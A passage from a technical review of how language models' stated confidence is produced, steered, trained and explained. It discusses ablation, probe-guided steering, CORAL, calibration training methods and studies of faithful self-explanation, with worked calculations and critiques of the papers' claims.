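| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 / 0.495 | 0.018 / 0.161 | 0.020 / 0.161 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 / 0.430 | 0.295 / 0.244 | 0.111 / 0.130 |
| Llama, Google searches | 0.507 / 0.453 | 0.245 / 0.273 | 0.088 / 0.199 |
| Qwen, Google searches | 0.551 / 0.485 | 0.374 / 0.304 | 0.103 / 0.159 |
| Llama, exam questions | 0.171 / 0.265 | 0.166 / 0.269 | 0.074 / 0.242 |
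| Qwen, exam questions | 0.281 / 0.310 | 0.261 / 0.298 | 0.188 / 0.263 |

The fall in Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 does not necessarily reflect a large gain in self-knowledge, because a model that always gives its average accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero. If such a model has accuracy a, its Brier score is a(1 − a). At 20% accuracy this is 0.16, almost exactly Llama's score after ablation.

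To tell whether Llama's confidence was still informative, we need to know its accuracy. For a well-calibrated model,

$$\mathrm{Brier} \approx a(1-a) - \mathrm{Var}(c)$$

where Var(c) is the variance of its confidences. With an accuracy of 30%, a Brier score of 0.161 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.22, which would mean that confidence still distinguished between answers. With an accuracy of 20%, it would imply almost no variation.

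The other results point to the second possibility. As the steering strength rose from 0.6 to 0.8, Llama's Brier score stayed between 0.161 and 0.163 and its ECE between 0.020 and 0.031. A model that already gave nearly every answer the same low rating would produce this pattern if its accuracy was about 20%. Ablation also makes each of the ten components give the same output for every question, so the ratings should vary less.

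At a steering strength of 0.8, Qwen's ECE and Brier score on PopQA were both 0.170. If a model rates every answer 0, both measures equal its accuracy, so Qwen was probably rating almost every answer 0 and getting about 17% of the questions right. This suggests that ECE gets worse at high strengths at least partly because steering pushes confidence below accuracy. The researchers suggest that strong steering also disrupts useful parts of the computation.

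Moderate steering seems to preserve some information. At a strength of 0.5, Qwen's Brier score was 0.130, better than the 0.141 a constant confidence would get at 17% accuracy. Llama's Brier score at the same strength was 0.146, better than after ablation, but its ECE was worse (0.063). The gains were small on the exam questions, where Qwen's best Brier score was 0.263, worse than the 0.25 from always reporting 50%.

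The paper doesn't report AUROC or the spread of confidences after the interventions. Either would help settle the matter, and AUROC would also show whether moderate steering improved discrimination or only preserved it.

Platt scaling, a simple formula, lowered ECE more than the best internal intervention in all four comparisons. The researchers fitted it on half of the ratings and tested it on the other half, where its ECE was 0.008 for Llama on PopQA. They present their intervention method as a complement to such formulas. The strength α is also similar to a fitted constant, because choosing it separately for each dataset gives the best results.

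The interventions can show that the ten components raised the rating for a single answer. Suppose ablating them lowers the rating for "Canberra" from 90 to 20. If ablation also lowers the ratings for nearly all other answers to 20, we have learned that the components are necessary for a high rating, but not why "Canberra" originally got 90 while another answer got 60.

### Steering towards a probe's estimate

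Miao and Ungar developed an intervention that varies by question. To find a direction that changes verbal confidence, they first gave models each question with 11 different prompts, most of which included a note about how cautious or confident to be. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for confidence ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, then averaged the differences over all the questions.

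Adding this direction while the model wrote its rating strongly shifted the confidence it reported. On competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence was 45% without steering, 18% with a strength of −0.75 and 86% with a strength of +0.75. A direction derived from mathematics also shifted ratings on other subjects, though only slightly in Qwen. Directions derived from base models also worked on versions of those models with further training.

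Miao and Ungar argue that comparing activations within a question controls for its difficulty and topic, and for the wording of the prompt. It does control for difficulty and topic, but not for wording, because the notes in the prompts separate the high ratings from the low ones. The direction could therefore represent an instruction to be cautious instead of the model's own assessment. Even then, steering would change the rating, much as adding the note to the prompt does.

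In the first stage of the full method, an accuracy probe predicts the model's chance of solving a problem, and isotonic regression, fitted on separate questions, corrects this prediction. In the second stage, which is a separate run, the model only rates its confidence, and the researchers choose a steering strength that should make the rating equal the corrected prediction. For example, Llama's average rating was 37.4% at a strength of −0.25 and 45.3% at zero. If its corrected prediction is 40%, a straight line between those points gives a strength of about −0.17. The final confidence is the average of 50 steered ratings.

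On competition mathematics, this reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The paper describes these as reductions by a factor of 4 to 7, but by its own figures the factors range from about 3.4 to 10.6.

The evaluation lacks a comparison with the probe's own prediction. If the probe predicts 0.40, the second stage can at best make the model write a number close to 40. The method could have reported 0.40 directly, without the 50 further ratings.

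The model's new confidence depends on the probe's predictions. If we swapped the predictions for two questions, 0.40 and 0.80, the steering strengths would be swapped too, and the model would tend to give the first question the higher rating. If the predictions were random, the ratings would tend to follow them too. The method would move the ratings toward targets from any source about as well, so its success doesn't show that the model has gained access to its own knowledge.

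The model's own assessment affects the steered rating mainly by moving it away from the target. The steering strength depends on the average response across questions, so if the model would normally rate a question much higher than average, the steered rating will probably end up above the target. The better the method works, the less the final rating depends on the model's own assessment.

The model still explains the number in a sense, because the probe reads the model's activations. A researcher can also write out every step from those activations to the target: a weighted sum, a step function and a choice of steering strength. That account is more faithful than what we have for most verbal confidence. But part of the explanation is the labelled attempts used to train the probe. The method adds a new route from the activations to the rating without fixing the original one.

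### Correcting probabilities with activations

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, use activations to correct the probabilities of multiple-choice options. They run the model once for each option and average the activations over the option's tokens. A small neural network then predicts the error in the option's probability p_j, which is 1 − p_j if the option is right and −p_j if it is wrong. The corrected probability is

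$$p'_j = \frac{\max(p_j + \gamma \tilde{r}_j,\,0)}{\sum_i \max(p_i + \gamma \tilde{r}_i,\,0)}$$

where r̃_j is the predicted error, shifted so that the errors for all the options add up to zero, and γ sets the strength. Suppose the options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the predicted errors are −0.2, 0.3, −0.05 and −0.05. With γ = 1, the corrected probabilities are 0.3, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.05. The second option is now the answer, so unlike temperature scaling, this method can change accuracy.

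CORAL is a calibrator that uses the model's activations as features. It never changes them, although the paper calls it a steering method. For Mistral on general exam questions, it raised accuracy from 61.3% to 64.2% and reduced ECE from 0.185 to 0.033. On reading questions, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 74.9%, while ECE barely changed (0.032 to 0.031).

A 13-point gain in accuracy means that the calibrator does some of the question answering. It learned from thousands of labelled reading questions, so a corrected confidence of 0.6 partly reflects that training. Some of what it learned also applies to other kinds of questions. Without retraining, it raised Mistral's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 61.9% to 73.5%.

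Miao and colleagues also tested whether a few SAE features could account for these gains. They chose 300 features based on how often they were active and how closely they tracked the errors, then removed them one at a time. ECE changed by an average of 0.0125 percentage points. Steering with groups of 50 to 300 features didn't help either. With 128 features, accuracy fell by 0.12 points and ECE rose by 0.14. They conclude that information about correctness is spread over many features, and that a trained probe can combine it.

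This is probably right, but the comparison with CORAL's improvement of more than 15 points overstates the case. Removing a feature changes the network's computation, whereas CORAL only adjusts the output, using labelled data. A fairer comparison would train a calibrator on the SAE features. The result also depends on which features are removed, since Patel and colleagues found individual uncertainty features whose removal lowered accuracy by up to 10 points.

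### A small circuit can read a distributed signal

*Wired for Overconfidence* attributes inflated ratings to a compact circuit, while the CORAL experiments suggest that no single feature matters much. These findings can both be true. Suppose 400 features each add 0.01 to an internal score, for a total of 4, and one late MLP turns that score into a rating. Removing one feature lowers the score by 0.25%, which would rarely change the rating, but removing the MLP's contribution stops the whole score from reaching the output.

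The circuit is also "compact" only in its number of components. Nine of Qwen's top ten components on PopQA were entire MLP blocks, a quarter of the model's 36, and each block contains thousands of neurons. A signal could be spread widely within those blocks and still count as part of a small circuit. The two papers also study different things, since one traces verbal confidence and the other corrects the probabilities of options.

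It is less clear whether the circuit for ratings receives the distributed information about correctness. *Wired for Overconfidence* argues that it mostly doesn't. Only three of the top ten components for retrieving the answer to a question were also in the top ten for confidence. The paper infers that the model represents its uncertainty where it retrieves facts, and that the confidence circuit fails to pass it on.

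The small overlap is weak evidence for this. One circuit produces a name and the other a number, so we would expect them to use different components near the output even if both relied on the same information. A direct test would shift the activations along a direction that predicts accuracy, keep the question and answer fixed, and measure the outputs of the ten confidence components. If those outputs barely changed while the same shift affected the model's choice of answer, the researchers' account would be much more convincing.

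## Comparing models before and after calibration training

Calibration training changes weights throughout a network, whereas ablation and steering change components that a researcher has picked. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a confidence of 0.9 before training and 0.7 afterwards. The model may have become better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, or it may have changed only how it reports an evaluation it was already making.

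Comparing AUROC before and after training partly shows what changed, since AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. If training only lowers the ratings without changing their order, as Platt scaling can, AUROC stays the same. But a rise in AUROC doesn't prove that the model has gained information. Its stated confidence may now reflect information it already had, because probes often find information about correctness that stated confidence leaves out.

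### Three training signals

One training signal comes from the model's own repeated attempts. A researcher samples, say, ten answers to a question, converts the share that agree into a confidence, and trains the model to state that confidence in a single attempt. This needs no answer key, unlike a variant that uses the share of answers that are correct. The two targets differ most when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, because agreement is then 100% and the share of correct answers is zero.

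Another signal is a proper scoring rule, which is a loss that a model minimises by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is one. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model reports c, the expected loss is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Only the first term depends on c, and it is zero when c = q. With q = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. The expected absolute error, however, is q + c(1 − 2q), which for q = 0.7 is lowest at c = 1, so training on it would teach the model to claim certainty.

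*ConfTuner* applies the Brier score to the probabilities of the confidence levels the model might write. In reinforcement learning, the negative of the score can serve as a reward. If this reward also shapes the answers, it needs an extra term, because a model could get a perfect score by giving answers that are certainly wrong with a confidence of 0. Adding one point for each right answer makes the best expected reward q − q(1 − q) = q², where q is the probability that the answer is right, so the reward rises with accuracy.

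The Brier score also improves when a model gains information. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a group of answers, then learns to split them into halves that are right 90% and 50% of the time, and reports 0.9 and 0.5. Its expected loss falls from 0.21 to 0.17. A better score after training could therefore come from better confidence reports, better information or both.

Label smoothing changes the training targets for the answer's own token probabilities. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct token towards 1. Smoothing lowers that target to 1 − β + β/K and gives every other token a target of β/K, where K is the number of possible tokens. With four tokens and β = 0.1, the targets are 0.925 and 0.025. These targets are the same for easy and hard questions, so smoothing discourages extreme probabilities without indicating which answers are likely to be wrong.

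Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, instruction-tuned models with and without label smoothing. On exam questions, smoothing cut the ECE of one Gemma 2 2B model from 0.341 to 0.020, while accuracy barely changed (53.3% to 53.1%). Smoothing helped small Llama 3 models much less. Huang and colleagues suggest that a narrow residual stream and a large vocabulary prevent small models from becoming overconfident in the first place. Gemma 2 2B is also small and has a 256,000-token vocabulary, but they attribute its large improvement to a built-in cap on its logits. By their own formula, however, a cap should make overconfidence harder.

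### Ordinary training changes confidence too

Base models are mostly well calibrated when they answer directly, as the theory of calibration from pretraining predicts. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The ECE of the answer probabilities was higher after instruction tuning in all nine comparisons, rising for example from 0.012 to 0.223 for Mistral 7B on exam questions. The ECE of verbal confidence was lower in six of the nine.

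That looks like a trade of one kind of calibration for another, but the results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest a duller explanation:

| Questions | Accuracy, base → tuned | Average verbal confidence, base → tuned | Verbal ECE, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 82.2% → 82.2% | 49.2% → 90.4% | 0.330 → 0.085 |
| Exam questions | 64.1% → 68.4% | 48.2% → 91.8% | 0.166 → 0.237 |
| Common sense | 70.8% → 75.9% | 46.8% → 91.1% | 0.240 → 0.159 |

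The base model's average confidence was just under 50% on every set, and the tuned model's was about 91%. In each case, the expected calibration error (ECE) is almost exactly the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Calibration therefore improved where accuracy was closer to 91% than to 50%, which is not evidence of better self-knowledge.

The choice of measure also matters for answer probabilities. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) found several cases where expected calibration error (ECE) fell after instruction tuning. But calibration got worse for every model and task when they used the probabilities of the option letters and checked every option instead of only the chosen one.

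In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute overconfidence to training on human preferences. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, such training tends to push the model's preference well beyond 70%. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option. Further training on questions from the relevant subject reduced ECE from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065. That training also teaches the model the subject, so some of the improvement may come from knowing more answers.

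Xiao and colleagues also argue that above a certain accuracy a model can't be perfectly calibrated. If a model can represent any set of probabilities, as they assume, this can't be right for ordinary ECE, because a model whose confidence always equals its average accuracy has an ECE of zero, however accurate it is.

Instruction tuning seems to harm calibration partly through how a model treats its own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that attributing those answers to the user narrowed the calibration gap between base and instruction-tuned models. The tuned models must therefore still have some of the information needed for better confidence estimates.

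Training for an unrelated purpose can also change a model's confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers six models fine-tuned on translation, reading comprehension or school mathematics. The researchers studied 12 confidence scores based on token probabilities or on agreement between outputs, for a total of 216 combinations of score, dataset and model. They measured how well each score ranks outputs by quality, which is discrimination, although they call it calibration. Discrimination fell in 112 combinations and rose in 104, and 43 of the falls and 47 of the rises were statistically significant.

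The researchers conclude that nobody can predict the direction of the change, but the even split between improvements and deteriorations may be partly an artefact. In all 18 combinations of model and dataset, the changes in two of their scores, average token probability and average token entropy, have opposite signs and nearly the same size, such as 0.626 and −0.638. High entropy means low confidence, so if the analysis treated high entropy as high confidence, it counted the same change once as an improvement and once as a deterioration. Several other scores that measure disagreement show the same pattern.

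The changes are still large, but many of them may reflect the models starting to do the task at all, since their outputs before fine-tuning were often just continuations of the text. Only two of the 110 declines between the first and last rounds of training were significant. Confidence also depended on how closely an output resembled the training data, apart from its quality. We therefore need to compare the model with one that received the same training without the calibration signal before we can credit a change to that signal.

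### Training the hedges and leaving the answers alone

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which Eikema and colleagues developed, comes closest to changing only the confidence a model reports. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and measured how often the other nine contradicted each one. They then added a hedge to each answer based on the level of agreement, such as "likely" for 55% to 70%, and trained the model on the hedged answers. The training data keeps the model's answers in their original proportions, so it doesn't indicate which answers are right. In theory, a model that learned this data perfectly would give the same answers as before, apart from the hedges.

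The model's answers stayed nearly the same after calibration training. The researchers drew 20 answers per question from the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 before and after training and grouped them by meaning. The distributions before and after training differed only slightly more than two sets of 20 answers from the original model did. Accuracy fell by up to 3.6 points.

The match between hedges and agreement improved much more. On Yona and colleagues' scale, where constant certainty scores 0.5, OLMo's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78 after training. The original model scored only 0.58 when asked to express uncertainty. On trivia questions from another source, the score also rose, from 0.53 to 0.77.

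The hedges have two weaknesses as reports of confidence. First, the lowest ones are far too strong for answers that are merely unstable. Agreement of 10% or less becomes "impossible", and 54% of OLMo's answers on the main question set came out as "impossible" or "almost impossible". Second, the hedges are noisy. When asked repeatedly who directed *Anything Else*, the trained model named Woody Allen with "certain", "very likely" and "quite likely", although the agreement behind all three is the same. The model may have learned to reproduce the chance variation in its targets, which were estimated from only nine samples.

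Calibration training improves the model's stated confidence, but it may also require a new computation. The original model's uncertainty appears as variation between sampled answers, while the trained model has to estimate that variation in a single attempt. It might use an estimate that was already in its activations before training, or it might learn to predict from the question how often its sampled answers would agree. We can't tell which from its hedges alone.

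### A failed prediction and its repair

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* predicted in advance that training Gemma 3 4B on confidence targets would make its verbal confidence better at separating right from wrong trivia answers. Each target was based on ten sampled answers to a question, ranging from 5% when none was right to 95% when all were. The plan was to keep only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model mistakes.

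The prediction failed. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed 893 of the 2,000 training questions, including nearly all those with low targets. The model could then do well in training by always stating 95% confidence, which it did on 98% of the test questions.

An unplanned repair put the removed questions back, and AUROC then reached 0.774. A before-and-after comparison also needs a control to rule out other causes of the gain. Here, a control model trained on the same answers, but with the confidence targets shuffled between questions, scored 0.501, so the gain didn't come from learning a format or from fine-tuning in general.

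The repaired model is more confident in answers that are more likely to be right, but it isn't calibrated. It gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. The answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time and those at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, which implies an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.17. The model uses these two values because most of its training targets were extreme, since Gemma got 48% of the training questions right in all ten attempts and 36% wrong in all ten.

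The study describes its result as compressing a ten-sample signal with an AUROC of 0.999 into one attempt. That signal is the number of right answers among the ten, so computing it requires an answer key. It would be surprising if this number didn't predict whether one more attempt was right. The training therefore gave Gemma information about its successes and failures, whereas Eikema and colleagues used only how often the model's answers agreed with each other.

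Before any training, a probe at a middle layer of Gemma separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.837, higher than the 0.774 of the repaired model's ratings. The repair could therefore have worked by connecting existing information to the rating, rather than by giving Gemma new self-knowledge. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the repaired model's accuracy had fallen by 7.5 points and it was rating a different set of answers. The study didn't repeat the probes after training.

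Its results on exam questions are even harder to interpret. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4% after training on trivia, a gain that new knowledge is unlikely to explain. The trained model also wrote its answers in a different format, and the control model gave a readable answer to only 66 of 498 questions.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) examined models before and after training. They suspected that verbal confidence is too high because it hardly depends on the answer. To test this, they gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B different answers to the same question and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each possible confidence rating. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.693. They counted distributions with a divergence of up to 0.1 as similar, and most pairs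 had a divergence close to zero.

That threshold can count quite different ratings as similar. If a model would rate one answer 1 with probability 0.7 and another 1 with probability 0.3, and otherwise rate them 0, the average ratings are 0.7 and 0.3 but the divergence is only 0.08. Some pairs also deserve similar ratings, such as two equally implausible wrong answers. A more direct test replaced the answer with blank padding. Confidence stayed high in the examples shown, which were Llama on trivia and Mistral 7B on logic questions. This doesn't hold for every model, since corrupting the answer lowered Gemma 3 27B's ratings in Kumaran and colleagues' patching experiment.

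The training method pairs a right answer with a wrong one for about 1,000 to 2,000 trivia questions. Two of its losses use the average ratings μ_r for the right answer and μ_w for the wrong one:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (\mu_r - \mu_w)\bigr), \qquad L_{\text{sum}} = \bigl|1 - (\mu_r + \mu_w)\bigr|$$

Ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 for the two answers give losses of 0.9 and 0.7, while ratings of 0.8 and 0.2 give losses of 0.4 and 0. A third loss is lower when the two answers have different rating distributions, and a fourth preserves the model's ability to answer. The four losses together are not a proper scoring rule. The margin loss behaves like the absolute error and keeps pushing ratings towards 1 and 0, so the objective does not guarantee calibration.

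The researchers also trained Gemma and Mistral on their data with the Brier loss from *ConfTuner*. This loss doesn't explicitly contrast two answers, but it still worked reasonably well, and Gemma's accuracy barely changed. The table gives ECE followed by AUROC.

| Model and questions | Before | Paired answers | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 0.219 / 0.527 | 0.062 / 0.774 | 0.057 / 0.827 |
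| Gemma, exams | 0.210 / 0.501 | 0.056 / 0.659 | 0.110 / 0.757 |
| Gemma, logic | 0.391 / 0.509 | 0.119 / 0.578 | 0.184 / 0.714 |
| Mistral, trivia | 0.328 / 0.516 | 0.145 / 0.747 | 0.081 / 0.803 |
| Mistral, exams | 0.353 / 0.515 | 0.287 / 0.627 | 0.360 / 0.708 |
| Mistral, logic | 0.518 / 0.521 | 0.356 / 0.593 | 0.248 / 0.631 |

The Brier loss produced better discrimination in all six rows. Ratings can evidently become informative without explicit training to make them depend on the answer, although the Brier loss may increase that dependence too.

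After the paired training, blanking out the answer made confidence drop sharply. Seo and colleagues also used attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers to estimate how much of one token reaches another. It showed more attention flowing from the answer to the confidence rating after training than before. In one example, they used integrated gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to the rating. This method adds up the output's slopes along a path from a blank input to the real one. The answer, "Exile", ranked outside the top ten tokens before training and third by step 500.

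The paper concludes that calibration improved because the model's confidence depended more on the answer. The experiments show that both changed, but the training rewarded the model for rating two answers differently, which it can't do without reading them. Dependence on the answer could therefore have increased whether or not it improved calibration. One useful control would be to train another copy with the right and wrong labels randomly swapped. That copy could also learn to react to the answer, and if it did so without becoming better calibrated, this would show that greater dependence on the answer isn't enough to improve calibration.

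### Separating self-knowledge from reporting

*Wired for Overconfidence* suggests tracing its confidence circuit through successive stages of training, from the pretrained model to the one trained on human feedback, to see when the circuit appears. To find out whether calibration training adds self-knowledge, a researcher would also have to hold the answers fixed, which could be done by having both versions of the model rate answers written by the original model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* suggests keeping the answers fixed during training, by having the model repeat its original answer word for word and add only a confidence.

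The researcher could then train a fresh probe on each version of the model, at the same layers and positions. If the probes score 0.80 both before and after training while the AUROC of verbal confidence rises from 0.55 to 0.78, the training probably improved the model's verbal report. If the probe's score rises to 0.90, a probe can read more information about correctness from the network than before. Some of that information may be crude, such as a learned rule that geometry answers are usually wrong, so the test should include topics absent from training.

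Probes can't establish which information the rating uses, but exchanging layers between the two versions could. Suppose the evaluation is complete by about layer 25, as the experiments on Gemma 3 27B suggest. The researcher could combine the early layers of one version with the late layers of the other and measure how well the ratings discriminate:

| Early layers | Late layers | If only the report improved | If only the evaluation improved |
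|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Poor | Poor |
| Original | Trained | Good | Poor |
| Trained | Original | Poor | Good |
| Trained | Trained | Good | Good |

Hybrids of the models from before and after calibration training might fail simply because their halves are incompatible. Miao and Ungar's steering directions from base models still worked after further training, which is some reason to expect the halves to be compatible. Hybrids built from a model trained on shuffled confidence targets would show how much damage the exchange itself does. For reinforcement learning with a Brier reward, the matching control is a model trained for the same number of updates with a reward only for correct answers.

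## Explanations in words and their readers

Probes and hybrid networks help researchers explain a model's confidence, but a user who sees "Canberra, 70%" needs a reason they can read. The obvious way to get one is to ask the model. Another is to measure what the model responded to and have the model describe only that.

### Building an explanation from conflicting evidence

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) describes CLUE, a method for explaining a fact-checking model's uncertainty that takes measurements before writing the explanation. The model reads a claim and two pieces of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. CLUE explains the entropy of the model's probabilities for these three verdicts, which is highest when all three are equally likely.

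CLUE first finds parts of the text that the model connects. It picks the attention head in the final layer that matters most to the verdict and records how strongly this head links each token in one text to each token in another. An algorithm then groups tokens with strong links. Neighbouring tokens in the same group form a span, and two linked spans from different texts form a pair. The pair's score is the average strength of the links between the two spans. CLUE compares the claim with each piece of evidence, and the two pieces of evidence with each other.

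GPT-4o then labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE puts the three highest-scoring pairs into a prompt, with instructions for the model to give its verdict and explain how these agreements and conflicts affect its confidence. A stronger version of CLUE also steers the model's attention while it writes. In 100 attention heads, it multiplies the weight on every token outside the chosen spans by 0.01, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. If the spans originally got 30% of a head's attention, they now get about 98%.

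*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the resulting text for the claim that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating the energy invested in building it. One piece of evidence is a denial that a professor ever said this. According to the explanation, the denial makes the system more certain that the claim is false, but the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" match the claim and make the system less certain. Those words come from the denial, which quotes the claim to reject it.

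A careful reader would not treat that quotation as support for the claim. The explanation could still be faithful, because a network might respond to the overlap in wording. But it could also be a by-product of splitting a sentence into spans and labelling them separately.

The labels are a more general problem because GPT-4o, not the model whose uncertainty needs explaining, marks which spans conflict. Sun and colleagues found that an open model could do the labelling almost as well, but any labeller judges only the text. Chen and colleagues found that a system's confidence may hardly change when passages contradict each other. For such a system, the explanation "the sources disagree, which lowers my certainty" would describe the sources correctly but misstate their effect on its confidence.

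### Testing whether CLUE names what matters

To measure faithfulness, Sun and colleagues insert a random adjective or adverb into the input and record two things: the absolute change in the model's entropy, and whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word. If explanations are faithful, they should mention the words that change the entropy most. The score is the correlation

$$r = \frac{\bar{\Delta}_{m} - \bar{\Delta}_{n}}{s}\sqrt{\frac{N_m N_n}{(N_m + N_n)^2}}$$

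where the two averages are the entropy changes for words that the explanation mentions (m) and doesn't mention (n), N_m and N_n are the numbers of such words, and s is the standard deviation of all the changes. Suppose explanations mention 20 of 100 inserted words. If the average change is 0.12 for those words and 0.10 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the correlation is 0.16.

The comparison method prompts the model to explain its uncertainty and point out conflicting or supporting spans, without telling it which spans to use.

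| Model and claims | Plain prompting | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, health | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, mixed topics | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo 2 13B, health | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| OLMo 2 13B, mixed topics | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 2 9B, health | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Gemma 2 9B, mixed topics | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

With plain prompting, explanations were slightly more likely to mention words that hardly mattered than words that did. CLUE removed this tendency, and with steering, four of the six positive correlations were statistically significant. But even at the highest correlation, 0.102, whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for only about 1% of the variation in entropy changes. On health claims, the scores were close to zero.

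The test also doesn't measure the direction of a change, because its score uses absolute changes. An explanation that a word lowered the model's certainty gets full credit even if the word raised it. In the windmill example, the test can't show whether the quotation made the system less certain.

Steering helped the models stick to the chosen spans slightly better. At best, an explanation covered 44% of the pairs in the prompt. Steering also operates while the model writes its verdict and explanation, so an altered network produces both.

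Sun and colleagues also had 12 people rank three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from plain prompting and one from each of CLUE's two versions. They report that CLUE's explanations came first 67–78% of the time, depending on the criterion, and plain prompting's 24–34%. These figures seem to combine the two versions of CLUE, since the shares add up to about 100%. If so, people choosing at random would have put CLUE first 67% of the time. CLUE's 67.8% on overall quality would then show essentially no preference, and its 73% on helpfulness would show a modest one.

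### Asking the model why

Plain prompting is close to what users do when they ask a model to explain itself. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, show that such an explanation may depend little on the model's real confidence. They had GPT-3.5 justify the same answer to a physics question three times, telling it to say in one that it was sure, in another that it was somewhat sure, and in another that it was not sure. The answer was that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity.

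All three explanations began with the fact that velocity is a vector, with a direction as well as a speed. In the confident version this fact supported the answer, but in the unsure version it was a reason for doubt, because the carts might be moving in different directions (although they were stuck together). The instruction determined the level of confidence, and the model gave a reason to match it.

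Later tokens can draw on activations from earlier ones, and the experiments on Gemma 3 27B suggest that its confidence ratings do. A model could in principle use the same activations to explain a rating, but whether it does is an empirical question. The claim in *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) that models can't report the causes of their outputs, because they lack access to the processes that produced them, is therefore too strong.

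Models seem to have some advantage in predicting themselves. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict, without reasoning first, details such as the fifth word of their own response or the choice they would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). However, the same network produces both the prediction and the behaviour, so a model could correctly predict that it will say "70%" without being able to explain why.

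### Hedges that match, without reasons

Some research aims only to make the wording of an answer match the model's uncertainty. *MetaFaith* tested 16 models on 10 datasets, using a version of Yona and colleagues' method, which compares how confident an answer sounds with how consistent the model's answers are across samples. The two generally matched poorly, and simply asking models to express uncertainty helped only a little. Methods that calibrate confidence to accuracy sometimes made the match worse.

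The paper's remedy is to have a language model write instructions based on ideas about human metacognition, such as reflecting on one's confidence before answering. Other models receive these instructions with every question. The instructions improved the match by up to 61%. Human judges preferred the new responses 83% of the time over those produced by a simple request for uncertainty.

These scores depend on another model's judgement of how decisive a sentence sounds. The scoring method in *MetaFaith* correlated at 0.67 with people's ratings of hedges such as "I think". The method from Yona and colleagues' earlier study correlated at only 0.21 in the same test, so scores that rely on it may not reflect how readers understand the wording.

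Even if a hedge perfectly matched the disagreement between samples, it wouldn't show the user what caused that disagreement. The same is true of the hedges that Eikema and colleagues trained models to use.

### The dispute over self-explanations

Much of the evidence on whether models explain themselves accurately concerns their answers, not their confidence. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) is an exception that tests reports about internal states. Four leading models from 2025 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, and they rated their strain from 1 to 7 with every action. They could also use a tool described as clearing "elevated processing strain", but it only returned a message that the reset was complete.

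Reported strain fell by an average of 1.17 points after models used this tool, although no run succeeded. A soothing description with a neutral message had about the same effect (1.29 points), so the description alone was enough. The effect persisted in two of the four models when they were told to ignore such language.

Part of the drop might have happened anyway, because the description told models to use the tool when they noticed strain, and unusually high ratings tend to fall the next time. But this can't explain why strain ratings also stayed lower over whole sessions than in a control group with a neutral tool. Szeider acknowledges that the description could have changed an internal state that the models reported accurately. The study therefore shows that these reports are poor evidence of progress on the task, but not that they describe the network inaccurately.

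Counterfactual explanations are easier to check, because they predict something specific about the model's behaviour. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven models simple descriptions of people or houses and asked for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a house costs more than $1.5 million. They then asked how the description would have to change for the model to predict the opposite. They checked each response by giving the model the changed description in a new conversation. They had also collected the model's predictions for every possible description, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse the prediction.

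When models could suggest any change, the changes almost always flipped the prediction but were far larger than necessary. To get a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house available in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When the researchers asked models for the smallest change that would work, they usually suggested changes that were too small. For predictions about income, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, models found the smallest change only 15% of the time.

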